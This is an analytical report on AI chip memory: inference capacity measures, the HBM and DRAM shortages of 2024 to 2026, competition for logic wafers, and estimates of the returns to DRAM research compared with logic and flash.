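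Other designers put the processor closer to the memory. Processing-in-memory adds small processors to the DRAM die itself, which Ma and Patterson say can provide 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt. But the software has to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate. Ma and Patterson prefer to put the logic on a separate die next to the memory, which gives only 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt but allows pieces of 16 to 32 gigabytes. The chip company d-Matrix, which places computation in or near memory, says that one rack of its machines can run the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 at 2 milliseconds per token. A single H100 needs at least 21 milliseconds, though a rack contains many more chips.

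### Why inference capacity outgrew arithmetic

The world's capacity for running AI agents has grown faster than its capacity for arithmetic, although one might expect the opposite if memory holds accelerators back. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines Epoch AI's figures for chip sales with a new measure of how well each chip runs agents. By this measure, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

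The new measure is the Inference Performance Index. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* compares chips on their memory and the connections between them, as well as on arithmetic. Nexithon Technologies reports that the index expresses each chip's output on a fixed workload as a number of GB300s. A GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agents, though it can do only 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic.

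The difference is larger than the GB300's advantage in either bandwidth (2.4 times) or memory (3.5 times). The 70-billion-weight model helps to explain why. Suppose every user must get at least 40 tokens a second, which allows 25 milliseconds per token. In that time the H100 can fetch 84 gigabytes. The weights take up 70, leaving 14 for KV caches. That is enough for ten users with 8,000 tokens each, but only seven fit in memory. The GB300 can fetch 200 gigabytes in the same time, which leaves 130 for KV caches, enough for 99 users, so it serves 14 times as many as the H100. The weights take up the same amount of memory and bandwidth however many users there are, so when they use up most of either, a modest increase in it greatly expands what is left for users.

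An operator could reduce this advantage over the H100 to less than threefold by spreading the model across a server of eight H100s, since each would then hold only an eighth of the weights. But most of the advantage returns with large models. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights fills 500 GB of the server's 640 GB, leaving 17.5 GB per accelerator for KV caches. A rack of 72 GB300s would have about 270 GB left per accelerator, 15 times as much.

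The connections between chips matter for a similar reason. Nexithon Technologies reports that linking the same generation of Nvidia chips in groups of 72 instead of eight raises their modelled capacity per chip by 1.9 times. Eight chips at 8 terabytes a second each need 7.8 milliseconds to read 500 gigabytes of weights, while 72 need 0.87 milliseconds. The larger group can use the time saved to fetch more KV caches if its connections are fast enough.

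Rubin's benchmark results follow the same pattern. NVIDIA reports that with equal numbers of requests, Vera Rubin gave each user 3 to 5 times the speed of a GB300 system, not far above its 2.75-fold advantage in bandwidth. When both systems had to provide at least 50 tokens a second per user, Vera Rubin produced more than 10 times as much total output per kilowatt.

These results are good evidence that memory and communication were limiting the older chips. If arithmetic had been the only limit, the capacity for running agents would have grown 2.6-fold, as arithmetic did. The results also count against the stronger claim that the memory wall must hold back each new generation of accelerators, because Nvidia improved memory and communication, and output rose by more than either arithmetic or bandwidth did.

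Some of that growth may be hard to repeat. Because model weights take up a fixed amount of memory, adding memory increases the space for KV caches by a larger percentage, but this effect weakens once most memory is already free for KV caches. Moving from groups of eight chips to groups of 72 was also a large single step. A GB300 has 3.5 times as much HBM as an H100, but DRAM density grew by only about 30% in the three years between them, so most of the increase came from using more DRAM silicon.

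## 2024 to 2026: whether memory limits how many AI chips are made

Designers can put more DRAM silicon beside each accelerator only if memory makers can supply it. HBM was probably the scarcest main component of AI chips from 2025 into 2026, so it limited how many accelerators the industry finished. The shortage slowed growth, but Nvidia's sales still doubled in the year to autumn 2026. The main cause is a lack of factories, although slow progress in DRAM density makes the shortage harder to end. Leading-edge logic is becoming scarce too.

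### Packaging first, then HBM

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers three components of AI chips: logic wafers from the newest processes, HBM, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. TSMC does most of this packaging with a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply of each component went to the chip designers Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD.

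In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI puts that capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and uses a figure of 90,000–110,000 for the end of 2026. As capacity grew, the designers' share dropped to 80–85%.

HBM became scarce as the packaging shortage eased. The four American designers were moving to chips with much more memory, such as Nvidia's B300 and Google's TPU v7, and by the second half of 2025 they were buying nearly all the HBM in the world. Their share had jumped in the first quarter of 2025, partly because Chinese buyers left the market. Samsung had shipped about $1.4 billion of HBM to China in December 2024 alone, almost a fifth of the world market for that quarter, just before new US export controls took effect.

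Epoch AI estimates that over 2025 as a whole, the four took more than 90% of HBM by value and more than 90% of CoWoS capacity, but only about 12% of leading-edge logic wafers. Most leading-edge wafers went into phones, PCs and networking chips. AI companies could therefore get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but they were already buying almost all the HBM, so they had to wait for new capacity to get more. Epoch AI concludes that HBM and packaging were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

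All three HBM makers had sold nearly everything they could produce, and customers reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. This is better evidence of a shortage than the high share of HBM bought by the largest designers of AI chips. That share doesn't prove a shortage by itself, because memory makers produce HBM almost entirely for AI chips, and those designers would buy most of it even in a glut.

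### How reliable the estimates are

The designers don't publish how many AI chips they make, so Epoch AI works out the number by dividing their revenue by estimated selling prices and adding chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It dates each chip's components to when factories probably used them, about ten weeks before the sale for logic and eight weeks for HBM and packaging. It then multiplies the number of chips by the amount of each component in a chip, with an allowance for defects, to get the total used.

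For the supply of HBM, Epoch AI uses dollars instead of gigabytes:

world HBM market = one maker's HBM revenue / that maker's share of the market

Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for the summer of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives Micron 21% of the market in the third quarter, which implies a world market of about $9.5 billion. If the true share were 18%, the market would be $11 billion. Because quarterly estimates are this uncertain, Epoch AI has more confidence in the yearly market totals that Micron stated publicly, $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

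The logic estimate is based on TSMC's revenue and an assumed wafer price. For 3-nanometre wafers, it is 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's figures. An error of that size would change the designers' share of logic by one or two percentage points, which would barely affect the gap between 12% and 90%. Measuring HBM by value probably overstates the designers' share of HBM gigabytes, if they bought more of the newest and most expensive stacks than other customers did.

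HBM was scarce even though the total memory bandwidth of AI chips was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second, equal to that of about 9 million GB300s. It multiplied shipments of each chip by the chip's bandwidth, but had to infer the mix of H100s and H200s from public statements because Nvidia reports their sales together and the H200 has much more memory. Assuming different versions of the chips gave totals of 68 to 75 million terabytes a second and annual growth of 4.0- to 4.5-fold.

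### Why memory takes a larger share of the cost

The four designers spent about $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. The table shows each component's share of spending, according to Epoch AI. The ranges in brackets reflect uncertainty in that component's own cost.

| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
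|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Logic | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

If all the other costs are also wrong, in the opposite direction, the range for memory's share widens to 42–62% in early 2024 and 54–73% in late 2025. These ranges overlap, but an error in the assumed HBM price would probably shift both estimates in the same direction, so the rise is more certain than the share in either period.

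In early 2024 the designers spent $1.08 on memory for every dollar they spent on everything else. By late 2025 they spent $1.70, or 57% more. Larger memories per processor die could explain the whole increase. An H100 has 80 gigabytes for one die, and a B300 has 288 gigabytes for two, which is 80% more per die. But designers were still selling other chips in late 2025, so the average increase in memory per die was less than 80%.

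Higher prices could also explain anywhere from none of the increase to slightly more than half, depending on whether Ma and Patterson's price figures are right. Those figures show the price of HBM per gigabyte rising 35% from 2023 to 2025, or about 30% over these seven quarters, which would leave an increase of only about 21% from larger memories. The price figures come from one bank's report, so the growth in memory per chip is the better-supported cause.

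Epoch AI measures what designers pay, so its figures can't show how much of any price increase came from stacks that cost more to make and how much from higher margins.

### The shortage of 2026

By 2026 the shortage had spread from HBM to nearly all memory. The table combines figures from the research firms TrendForce and Counterpoint, reported in TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*, TechRadar, and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The figure for the second quarter of 2026 is calculated from the growth rate for the third.

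| Quarter | World DRAM revenue | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $41 billion | 31% |
| Fourth, 2025 | $54 billion | 29% |
| First, 2026 | $97 billion | 81% |
| Second, 2026 | $155 billion | 59% |
| Third, 2026 | $193 billion | 25% |

Counterpoint puts DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 369% above a year earlier. Its figure of 4% for the growth in bits is relative to the previous quarter, as 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) specifies, so the two can't be compared directly. If bits had grown 4% in each of the last four quarters, they would have risen 17% over the year, and the average price per bit would have quadrupled.

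The steepest increase came early in the year, when TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM (everything except HBM) to rise 90–95% in a single quarter. For the fourth quarter, it expects a rise of 10–15%. Evertiq attributes the slowdown to long-term agreements, which now cap prices on nearly half of the volume customers buy, and to PC and phone makers nearing the most they can afford. Even after signing multi-year agreements, North American cloud companies ordered more server memory, and those extra orders were the main cause of the third quarter's price rises.

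Older chips became expensive too. An 8-gigabit (one-gigabyte) DDR4 chip reached a record $27.50 in October, more per gigabyte than the newer DDR5 chip cost in September. The three largest makers are moving production to newer processes, and smaller firms that still make older chips have gained. Revenue at the Taiwanese maker Nanya rose 60% in one quarter.

Phone and PC shipments fell about 20%, according to TechRadar. Samsung's phone and network division reported an operating loss in the same quarter that the whole company reported a record profit.

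AI now uses a lot of conventional DRAM, because agents run programs and search files on ordinary processors (CPUs). 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports Counterpoint's estimate that AI data centres used to have four GPUs for every CPU, now have two, and are heading towards one. Each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

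### HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for wafers

HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but revenue from the DDR memory used in servers and PCs rose sixfold. HBM's share of DRAM revenue therefore fell, from about 23% to about 10% if Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is right.

ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that HBM prices were lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, because HBM3E had become cheaper and HBM4 was late. This conflicts with Epoch AI's remark that excess demand for HBM made prices spike in early 2026. The spike was in conventional DRAM prices. HBM prices probably lagged because a few large customers had agreed on them in advance.

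By then HBM sold at close to the same price per bit as conventional DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*. A wafer of HBM yields about a third as many good bits as a wafer of conventional DRAM, so it brought in about a third as much revenue. At the recent average DRAM price of about $2 per gigabit, HBM would need to sell for about $6 per gigabit to earn as much per wafer. Counterpoint expects HBM4 to approach $4, and the top of TrendForce's range for 2027 is $5.50.

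*The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that all three large makers acknowledge favouring HBM over other DRAM. In the short run, that choice reduced the DRAM revenue share of SK hynix, which depends most on HBM, from 39% to 25% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Its share recovered to 29% in the third quarter, when it raised prices sharply for cloud customers.

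HBM supply is therefore more flexible than it would seem from the 90% figure, because AI companies can outbid phone makers for DRAM wafers even if they can't outbid them for finished HBM. If HBM makes up 10% of all DRAM bits and needs three times as many wafers per bit as conventional DRAM, it uses about a quarter of DRAM wafers. Doubling HBM output would use another quarter and cut conventional DRAM output by a third. Memory makers would still need more equipment for drilling vias and stacking dies, and the servers around the accelerators would also be short of DRAM.

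### Why supply responds slowly

Upgrading existing factories used to be the quickest way to add supply, but slow density growth has taken that option away. When density grew 39% a year, the same number of wafers held 93% more bits after two years. At 9% a year, they hold only 19% more.

Building and equipping a new chip factory takes two years or more, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI. Sean (2026) writes in *Who Makes DRAM?* that supply is held up by the wait for clean rooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines. The machines also have long waiting times, and Howard, who follows the memory market at TechInsights, adds that makers have to divide their investment between DRAM and flash, which are both scarce.

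Packaging capacity can be expanded faster than DRAM capacity because DRAM factories take longer to build. TSMC multiplied its CoWoS packaging capacity by about 2.6 in 2024 and nearly doubled it again in 2025, and the packaging bottleneck eased within about a year. The main new DRAM factories won't start production until 2028, according to Counterpoint. CSIS thinks SK hynix's planned plants in the United States and South Korea are unlikely to relieve the memory shortage before late 2027.

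Memory makers now have enough money to expand. TechInsights expects Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to have about $300 billion left from their DRAM businesses in 2026 after paying for investment, 65% more than in the previous ten years combined. But those ten years included gluts that made the industry wary of building too much. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) says overcapacity is a risk again.

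Forecasts for the next few months conflict. TrendForce expects bit shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. Both could be right if the sources mean supply for customers without long-term contracts. A drop that large in total output would be extraordinary when no factory is closing.

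### Too few factories, or a limit of the technology

Each of memory's many past shortages ended in a glut. Howard asks whether this one will too, or whether scarcity could become normal. In *AI Is Not a Cycle*, tspasemiconductor argues that AI demand has made memory structurally short of supply, and CIGI also calls the shortage structural. TechInsights, in *The Chip Insider*, describes memory as still fundamentally cyclical, but less so than before because most HBM is not a commodity.

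In these arguments, "structural" mostly refers to demand, investment and trade barriers, all of which could change without any change in the DRAM cell. A technological limit would instead mean that makers can't lower the cost of a bit much further, however many factories they build.

Most of the current evidence points to a lack of factories, rather than slow technical progress, as the main cause of the shortage. If slow progress were the main cause, production costs would have risen along with prices, but margins have soared instead. At the 81% gross margin that Micron forecast earlier in 2026, a gigabyte selling for the recent average of $15 would cost only about $3 to make. Flash prices also soared, by Choi's figures, even though flash density is still growing much faster than DRAM density. The timing doesn't fit a technical cause either, because DRAM density had been growing slowly for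 about ten years, and prices were still falling shortly before the shortage.

Slow growth in DRAM density may be one reason TrendForce expects DRAM to stay scarce after flash supply has recovered, since upgrades to existing factories still add many more bits in flash than in DRAM. But the scarcity could also come from HBM's use of DRAM wafers.

The years after 2028 will be a better test. If the only problem is a lack of factories, prices should collapse when new ones open and then return to their old trend. That trend, an 8% annual fall from $3 per gigabyte in 2024, reaches about $2 in 2029. If DRAM is close to a technological limit, prices should also drop, because they are now far above cost, but they would hardly fall after that, and every increase in demand would need a matching increase in wafers.

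Long-term contracts will make prices harder to interpret. They hold prices down now, and Counterpoint expects them to support prices in 2027. TechInsights also expects margins to settle above their historical average. The number of wafers that memory makers process and the number of good bits per wafer would be more reliable evidence than prices.

### Whether logic becomes the tighter input

Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter it announced in November 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing, so some of this growth may reflect higher prices. Still, Nvidia is the largest buyer of HBM, and it evidently got enough to keep growing quickly.

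Logic production had spare capacity in 2025 but is now losing it. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving their accelerators to TSMC's 3-nanometre process (N3) in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC had already raised its N3 output from about 72,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2024 to 400,000 in the last quarter of 2025. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports SemiAnalysis's forecast that AI will take about 86% of N3 capacity by 2027, and that TSMC can't build enough capacity for at least two more years.

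When AI chips used 12% of leading-edge wafers, their designers could in principle have increased their wafer use eightfold by outbidding everyone else. At 86% of N3, they could increase it by only about 16%. Some of the capacity they are gaining comes from weak demand for phones, and expensive memory has probably weakened that demand further. The memory shortage may therefore have freed some logic wafers for AI.

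Designers can also stretch the supply of DRAM by putting fewer dies in each memory stack. With the shorter stacks reportedly planned for Rubin Ultra, the same number of DRAM dies makes 50% more stacks. It is harder to save logic dies this way, because a processor designed to use two large ones can't easily drop one.

Epoch AI expects HBM to stay scarce through 2027 while logic becomes a more serious limit. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* already lists N3 logic wafers among the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, and also reports a shortage of memory capacity. The main limit probably alternates between logic and memory, depending on how much memory designers put in each chip and which factories open first. A shortage of EUV machines could also limit both, since logic and DRAM factories both need them and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. According to a post on the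 industry forum SemiWiki, SemiAnalysis's founder Dylan Patel suggested in March 2026 that these machines would be the next bottleneck.

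## Whether research returns are lower in memory than in logic

New factories can end a shortage, but fitting more bits on each wafer takes research. DRAM density has slowed more than logic density since the 2000s, either because DRAM research achieves less or because it grew more slowly. Micron's accounts suggest that lower returns are the main reason. Its research spending, adjusted for wages, nearly tripled between 2012 and 2025, yet density growth fell sharply. A rough estimate puts r for DRAM density at 0.9 to 1.8 since 2016, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 for logic density. Returns are therefore probably lower in DRAM, but the ranges overlap, and logic's returns have also fallen a lot.

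### Estimating r from growth rates

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, start from a standard equation for technical progress:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is the level of the technology, such as bits per square millimetre, and I is the research done each year. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers active at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as the technology improves, and θ is a constant.

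If A grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side can't change, so I^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. That requires λ times the growth rate of research to equal β times the growth rate of the technology, which gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of output / growth rate of research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same ratio for AI algorithms. The ratio is easiest to calculate by counting doublings. On a steady growth path, cumulative research grows at the same rate as yearly research, so counting doublings of either gives the same result.

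The method assumes that output and research both grow steadily, that λ and β stay constant, and that the research counted is the research that produced the progress. Erdil and colleagues consider the results rough estimates. It is hard to decide how broadly to define the field, because research in a narrow new field grows very fast from a low base. Higher spending may also raise researchers' pay without producing more research. Erdil and colleagues also found that in many real cases, no measure of research fits the data significantly better than assuming that research has no effect.

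### The yardstick for logic

The best-known estimate for chips comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020). They measured output by the number of transistors on a processor, which doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. They measured research by adding up the spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the average income of college-educated men. The number of researchers this money could have hired rose 18-fold.

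An 18-fold rise is 4.2 doublings. Over the same 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times, so r is 21.5/4.2, or about 5. Bloom and colleagues express this as a β of 0.2, with λ set to 1.

They found a higher return to each doubling of research for chips than for anything else they studied. Their β for the whole US economy is 3.4, which means an r of only 0.3. Their headline finding, that chip research became 18 times less productive, does not show that returns were low. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, and it fell because the number of researchers grew so much.

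The estimate of r depends on whose research is counted. The narrowest measure for the whole industry weights each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. By that measure research rises only 8-fold, which gives an r of about 7. A broad measure gives a 26-fold rise and an r of 4.6. Intel's research alone grew 347-fold, which would give an r of 2.5, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The *Online Appendix* to the paper (2019) also measures output as the productivity of the whole semiconductor industry, which gives a β of about 0.3 and an r of about 3.

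The sample includes the memory makers Micron, SK hynix, Samsung and Toshiba, although some versions halve the weight of Micron, SK hynix and the conglomerates. Bloom and colleagues so count memory research as an input but leave memory chips out of the output. If memory research grew faster than the rest, their r is too low for logic. Excluding memory research entirely would also be wrong, because DRAM makers proved many of the processes that logic makers later used.

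In another estimate, Davidson (2023) put the return for computing hardware at about 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, based on GPUs from 2006 to 2022. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses this estimate. There appears to be no published estimate for memory alone.

An r of 5 is too high for logic density today. Density has recently grown by 10–16% a year, or 1.4 to 2.1 doublings a decade. If research on logic has kept doubling about every ten years, as it did in Bloom and colleagues' data, r for logic density is now 1.4 to 2.2. Part of the drop comes from measuring density instead of the number of transistors on a processor, which also rises when the die gets bigger.

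### What Micron spent on research

The memory estimates below are original calculations, not published results. They use figures from Micron, the large memory maker with the simplest accounts. DRAM made up 87–95% of its sales from 2000 to 2002, according to Micron's annual report, so nearly all of its research then concerned DRAM. Micron has since also become a large flash maker.

The table converts spending to 2012 wages by assuming that researchers' pay rises 3% a year.

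| Fiscal year | Research spending | At 2012 wages | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $656 million | $860 million | 21% |
| 2004 | $755 million | $960 million | 17% |
| 2005 | $604 million | $740 million | 12% |
| 2010 | $570 million | $600 million | 7% |
| 2012 | $910 million | $910 million | 11% |
| 2025 | $3.8 billion | $2.6 billion | 10% |
| 2026 | $5.9 billion | $3.9 billion | 4% |

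The figures for 2010 and 2012 are nine-month totals from Micron (2011) and Micron (2012), scaled up. The 2025 figure combines the first half of the year, from Micron's *Record results and outlook reflect strategic value of memory in AI era* (2026), with two quarters from Google's finance pages. The figure for the last quarter of 2026 comes from 财联社's *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026), and the figure for the quarter before it is assumed to be midway between those for the quarters on either side.

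Adjusted for wage growth, Micron's research effort was about the same in 2012 as in 2003. It then grew 2.8-fold by 2025, or about 8% a year.

Micron's growth may overstate the growth of DRAM research overall. Most DRAM makers have left the business, so the remaining ones do some of the work the others used to do. Micron has also taken on flash and HBM, which leaves less of its budget for increasing the density of ordinary DRAM. Wages are an imperfect guide to research costs, since a memory laboratory also needs test wafers and expensive machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending, but Micron's totals don't allow that.

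Samsung and SK hynix are larger than Micron. DIGITIMES, citing TechInsights, reports that South Korean chip suppliers, mainly these two, spent $8.0 billion on research in 2023, or 8.1% of the world total. The figure includes Samsung's work on logic, and a single year can't show growth. Adding Micron's roughly $3 billion suggests that the three big memory makers account for about a tenth of the world's spending on chip research.

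### Returns to research on DRAM density

The simplest comparison assumes that research on DRAM and logic grew equally fast. At the commonly quoted rates of 7% a year for DRAM density and 16% for logic, r for DRAM is a little under half of r for logic. But DRAM density has probably grown by 9–10% a year since 2016, and logic density by only about 10% a year since 2020. Those rates make the two returns almost equal, so the comparison depends heavily on which density figures one trusts.

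Using Micron's actual spending creates a different problem. Its yearly research hardly grew from 2003 to 2012, while DRAM density doubled more than four times, so dividing one growth rate by the other would give an absurd r of nearly 50. The method fails here because Micron's research did not grow steadily.

Cumulative research gives a more sensible answer, as long as λ is close to 1. If the relevant research grew 7% a year before 2003, the total by then equalled about 15 years of work at the 2003 rate. If it grew 20% a year, the total equalled about 5 years. Nine more years at the 2003 rate then raised the total 1.6-fold in the first case and 2.8-fold in the second. From 2012 to 2025, Micron did the equivalent of 23 years of research at the 2012 rate, which raised the total another 2.0-fold and 2.6-fold respectively.

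| Output | Doublings of output | Doublings of research | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor, 1971–2014 | 21.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Logic density, recent rate per decade | 1.4–2.1 | 1.0 (assumed) | 1.4–2.2 |
| DRAM density, 2003–2012 | 4.3 | 0.7–1.5 | 3–6 |
| DRAM density, 2012–2025 | 1.3–3.0 | 1.0–1.4 | 0.9–3.1 |
| DRAM density, 2016–2025 | 0.9–1.2 | 0.7–1.0 | 0.9–1.8 |

The range for 2012 to 2025 is wide because the sources disagree about when density slowed. The lower output figure is based on a doubling every ten years throughout, and the higher one on fast growth lasting until 2016. Measuring from 2016 avoids most of this disagreement.

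Before 2012, research on DRAM density seems to have had about the same return as research on processors. Since 2016, its return has probably been about three quarters of logic's, based on the midpoints of the two ranges, but it could be anywhere from less than half to slightly more than logic's at the extremes. If research across the whole DRAM industry grew 5% a year after 2016, instead of the 8% at Micron, the ratio of growth rates gives an r of 1.8 to 2.0, the same as for logic.

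Measuring output per dollar changes the comparison considerably. The amount of DRAM a dollar could buy grew about 9% a year from 2010 to 2024, which gives an r of about 1.1 at Micron's rate of research growth. Davidson's figure of 5.2 for GPUs is almost five times as high, but GPU designers can also gain from simpler number formats and specialised instructions, which do little for a chip that only stores data. By some estimates, the cost of a transistor has barely fallen for several generations. If those estimates are right, research on logic has recently had almost no return in transistors per dollar, and a lower return than research on DRAM.

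### Flash and HBM

The next table divides each of several rates of improvement in memory by 8% a year, the growth rate of Micron's research. Because it uses growth rates rather than cumulative totals, the results for DRAM fall at the lower end of the range above.

| Output | Period | Change per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM bits per mm² | 2016–2025 | 9–10% | 1.1–1.2 |
| Flash bits per mm² | 2016–2026 | 21% | 2.4 |
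| Flash bits per mm² (Sandisk) | 2023–2026 | 15% | 1.7 |
| HBM bandwidth per stack | 2013–2026 | 24% | 2.7 |
| HBM bandwidth per die | 2013–2026 | 11–16% | 1.3–1.8 |
| HBM bandwidth per dollar | 2023–2025 | −14% | below zero |

Flash density has had about twice the return of DRAM density, if research on both grew equally fast. Its r is at least as high as the recent estimate for logic. The flash estimate depends heavily on the period chosen, which begins soon after makers started stacking cells. A similar calculation for the last years of planar flash would have given a much lower estimate, and nobody could have inferred from it that a new cell was about to restore fast growth.

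The HBM figures are less reliable. Bandwidth per die grew 11% a year if the endpoint is a 16-die stack at HBM4's standard speed, but 16% if it is the faster 12-die stack in Nvidia's Rubin. HBM was also a new product in 2013, so research on it must have grown much faster than Micron's total. If HBM research doubled every four years, r for bandwidth per stack would fall from 2.7 to about 1.2. This is the boundary problem that Erdil and colleagues describe, and it is worst for young technologies.

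Research doesn't make bandwidth more expensive, so a negative return on bandwidth per dollar can't be taken literally. The return is calculated from Ma and Patterson's price estimates, which don't separate costs from profits. Ma and Patterson expect HBM and ordinary DRAM prices to keep diverging in the long run, despite the price surge of 2026. If costs follow the same pattern, HBM research will keep making memory faster without making each unit of bandwidth cheaper.

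The return on memory research therefore varies by technology and metric. It is low for DRAM density, higher for flash density and HBM bandwidth, and unknown for the manufacturing cost of HBM.

### Rival explanations and the test of 2026

Low estimated returns might have a cause other than the difficulty of the research. Companies might have spent too little, aimed at other goals, or waited for tools that nobody had built. The profits of 2026 allow a partial test because they remove the shortage of money. Micron earned $85 billion in the 2026 financial year, about ten times as much as the year before. In its last quarter it spent $1.91 billion on research, 83% more than a year earlier. (财联社 adds that operating expenses included a $500 million patent licence. If Micron counted all of that as research, the underlying increase was about 34%.)

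#### Thin budgets

Memory makers go through years of losses, which could discourage long research projects. Micron cut its research spending by 20% between 2004 and 2005, but it spent $231 million on research in the spring quarter of 2012, when it had an operating loss of $191 million.

The timing doesn't support this explanation. Micron's research budget was flat in the 2000s, when density was growing quickly, and rose steeply in the years when density slowed. At the recent rate of return in logic, DRAM research would have needed to grow by only 4–6% a year, but Micron's grew by 8%. The same companies also achieved twice the growth in density in flash, through the same cycles of profit and loss. They might have given flash a larger share of their research, but that would not explain why a growing total did so little for DRAM.

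Having fewer companies could lower or raise research returns. Three makers may feel less pressure to improve than twenty did, but they also repeat less of one another's work.

If a lack of money was slowing density growth, that growth should speed up. In the equation for technical progress, an 83% rise in spending, or 77% after adjusting for wages, raises the growth rate of density by 77% when λ is 1. Density would then grow 16% a year instead of 9%, and a new generation every two years would be about 34% denser instead of 19%. With a λ of 0.4, *GATE*'s central estimate before further adjustments, density would grow only about 11% a year, or 24% per generation. The effect would fade as progress got harder.

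These gains would appear in about 2031 if they take the five years that Bloom and colleagues allow between research and its effect on the industry's productivity. Micron's next generation, 1δ, is due in 2027, and Micron must have done most of the work on it before the boom. One generation also wouldn't be enough to distinguish a 24% gain from the usual 20%.

Most of the new money is going into production rather than research. Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported that Micron would invest more than $25 billion in the 2026 financial year, mainly to increase production, and over $10 billion more than that in 2027. Micron's research spending fell from 10% of revenue to about 4%. But in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, 박 (2026) reports that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, says the company is raising its investment in technology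 and products as well as manufacturing.

#### Research aimed at power and speed

Density growth may have slowed because engineers were working on other features. Patel and colleagues say that power use improved more than any other feature of DRAM in the decade to 2024, and HBM bandwidth also grew quickly. If some of Micron's research went into such improvements, an estimate that counts all of its research but only the gain in density would understate the return.

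This probably explains part of the gap, but not most of it. Patel and colleagues attribute the saving in power largely to LPDDR, a low-power type of DRAM that sits closer to the processor and uses shorter wires. LPDDR needs about a tenth as much energy as DDR5 modules to move each bit. But only the packaging has changed, and the memory cells are much the same. Makers have also always had a reason to improve density, because they cut costs by fitting more bits on a wafer.

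Recent prices have made density more attractive. An HBM wafer brought in less revenue than a wafer of ordinary DRAM in 2026, and 박 reports that Micron expects the difference in profitability to narrow as HBM prices rise. If density progress was slow only because engineers were working on other goals, some should now return to density, and it should improve even at companies whose total research budget doesn't grow. Slower progress in HBM bandwidth at the same time would be stronger evidence, since it would show makers trading one goal for the other.

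#### Tools made for other chips

Memory makers buy their machines from companies that also supply logic makers. Research at those suppliers doesn't appear in Micron's accounts, so Micron's own spending can't explain all of its progress. DRAM might also have stalled because toolmakers developed what logic needed most, such as finer printing, while DRAM needed deeper holes and more even coatings.

EUV lithography supports part of this argument, because logic makers adopted it first and it did little for DRAM density. Flash is a counterexample. Toolmakers developed machines to etch and coat very deep holes for it, so they evidently respond to memory makers when there is a product to build. DRAM makers can use some of the same machines, but their capacitors need smaller holes packed more closely together.

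If DRAM progress depends on better tools, it should follow the makers' spending on equipment more closely than their spending on research. Density should also rise at all three large makers at about the same time, soon after a new machine becomes available. If the company that spends the most on its own research were ahead of the others, that would be evidence against this explanation.

#### Physical limits

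The timing best fits the explanation that the DRAM cell became harder to improve. Returns fell as its capacitor became harder to make and its signal grew weaker. The same companies did better with flash density and HBM bandwidth, which depend little or not at all on that cell.

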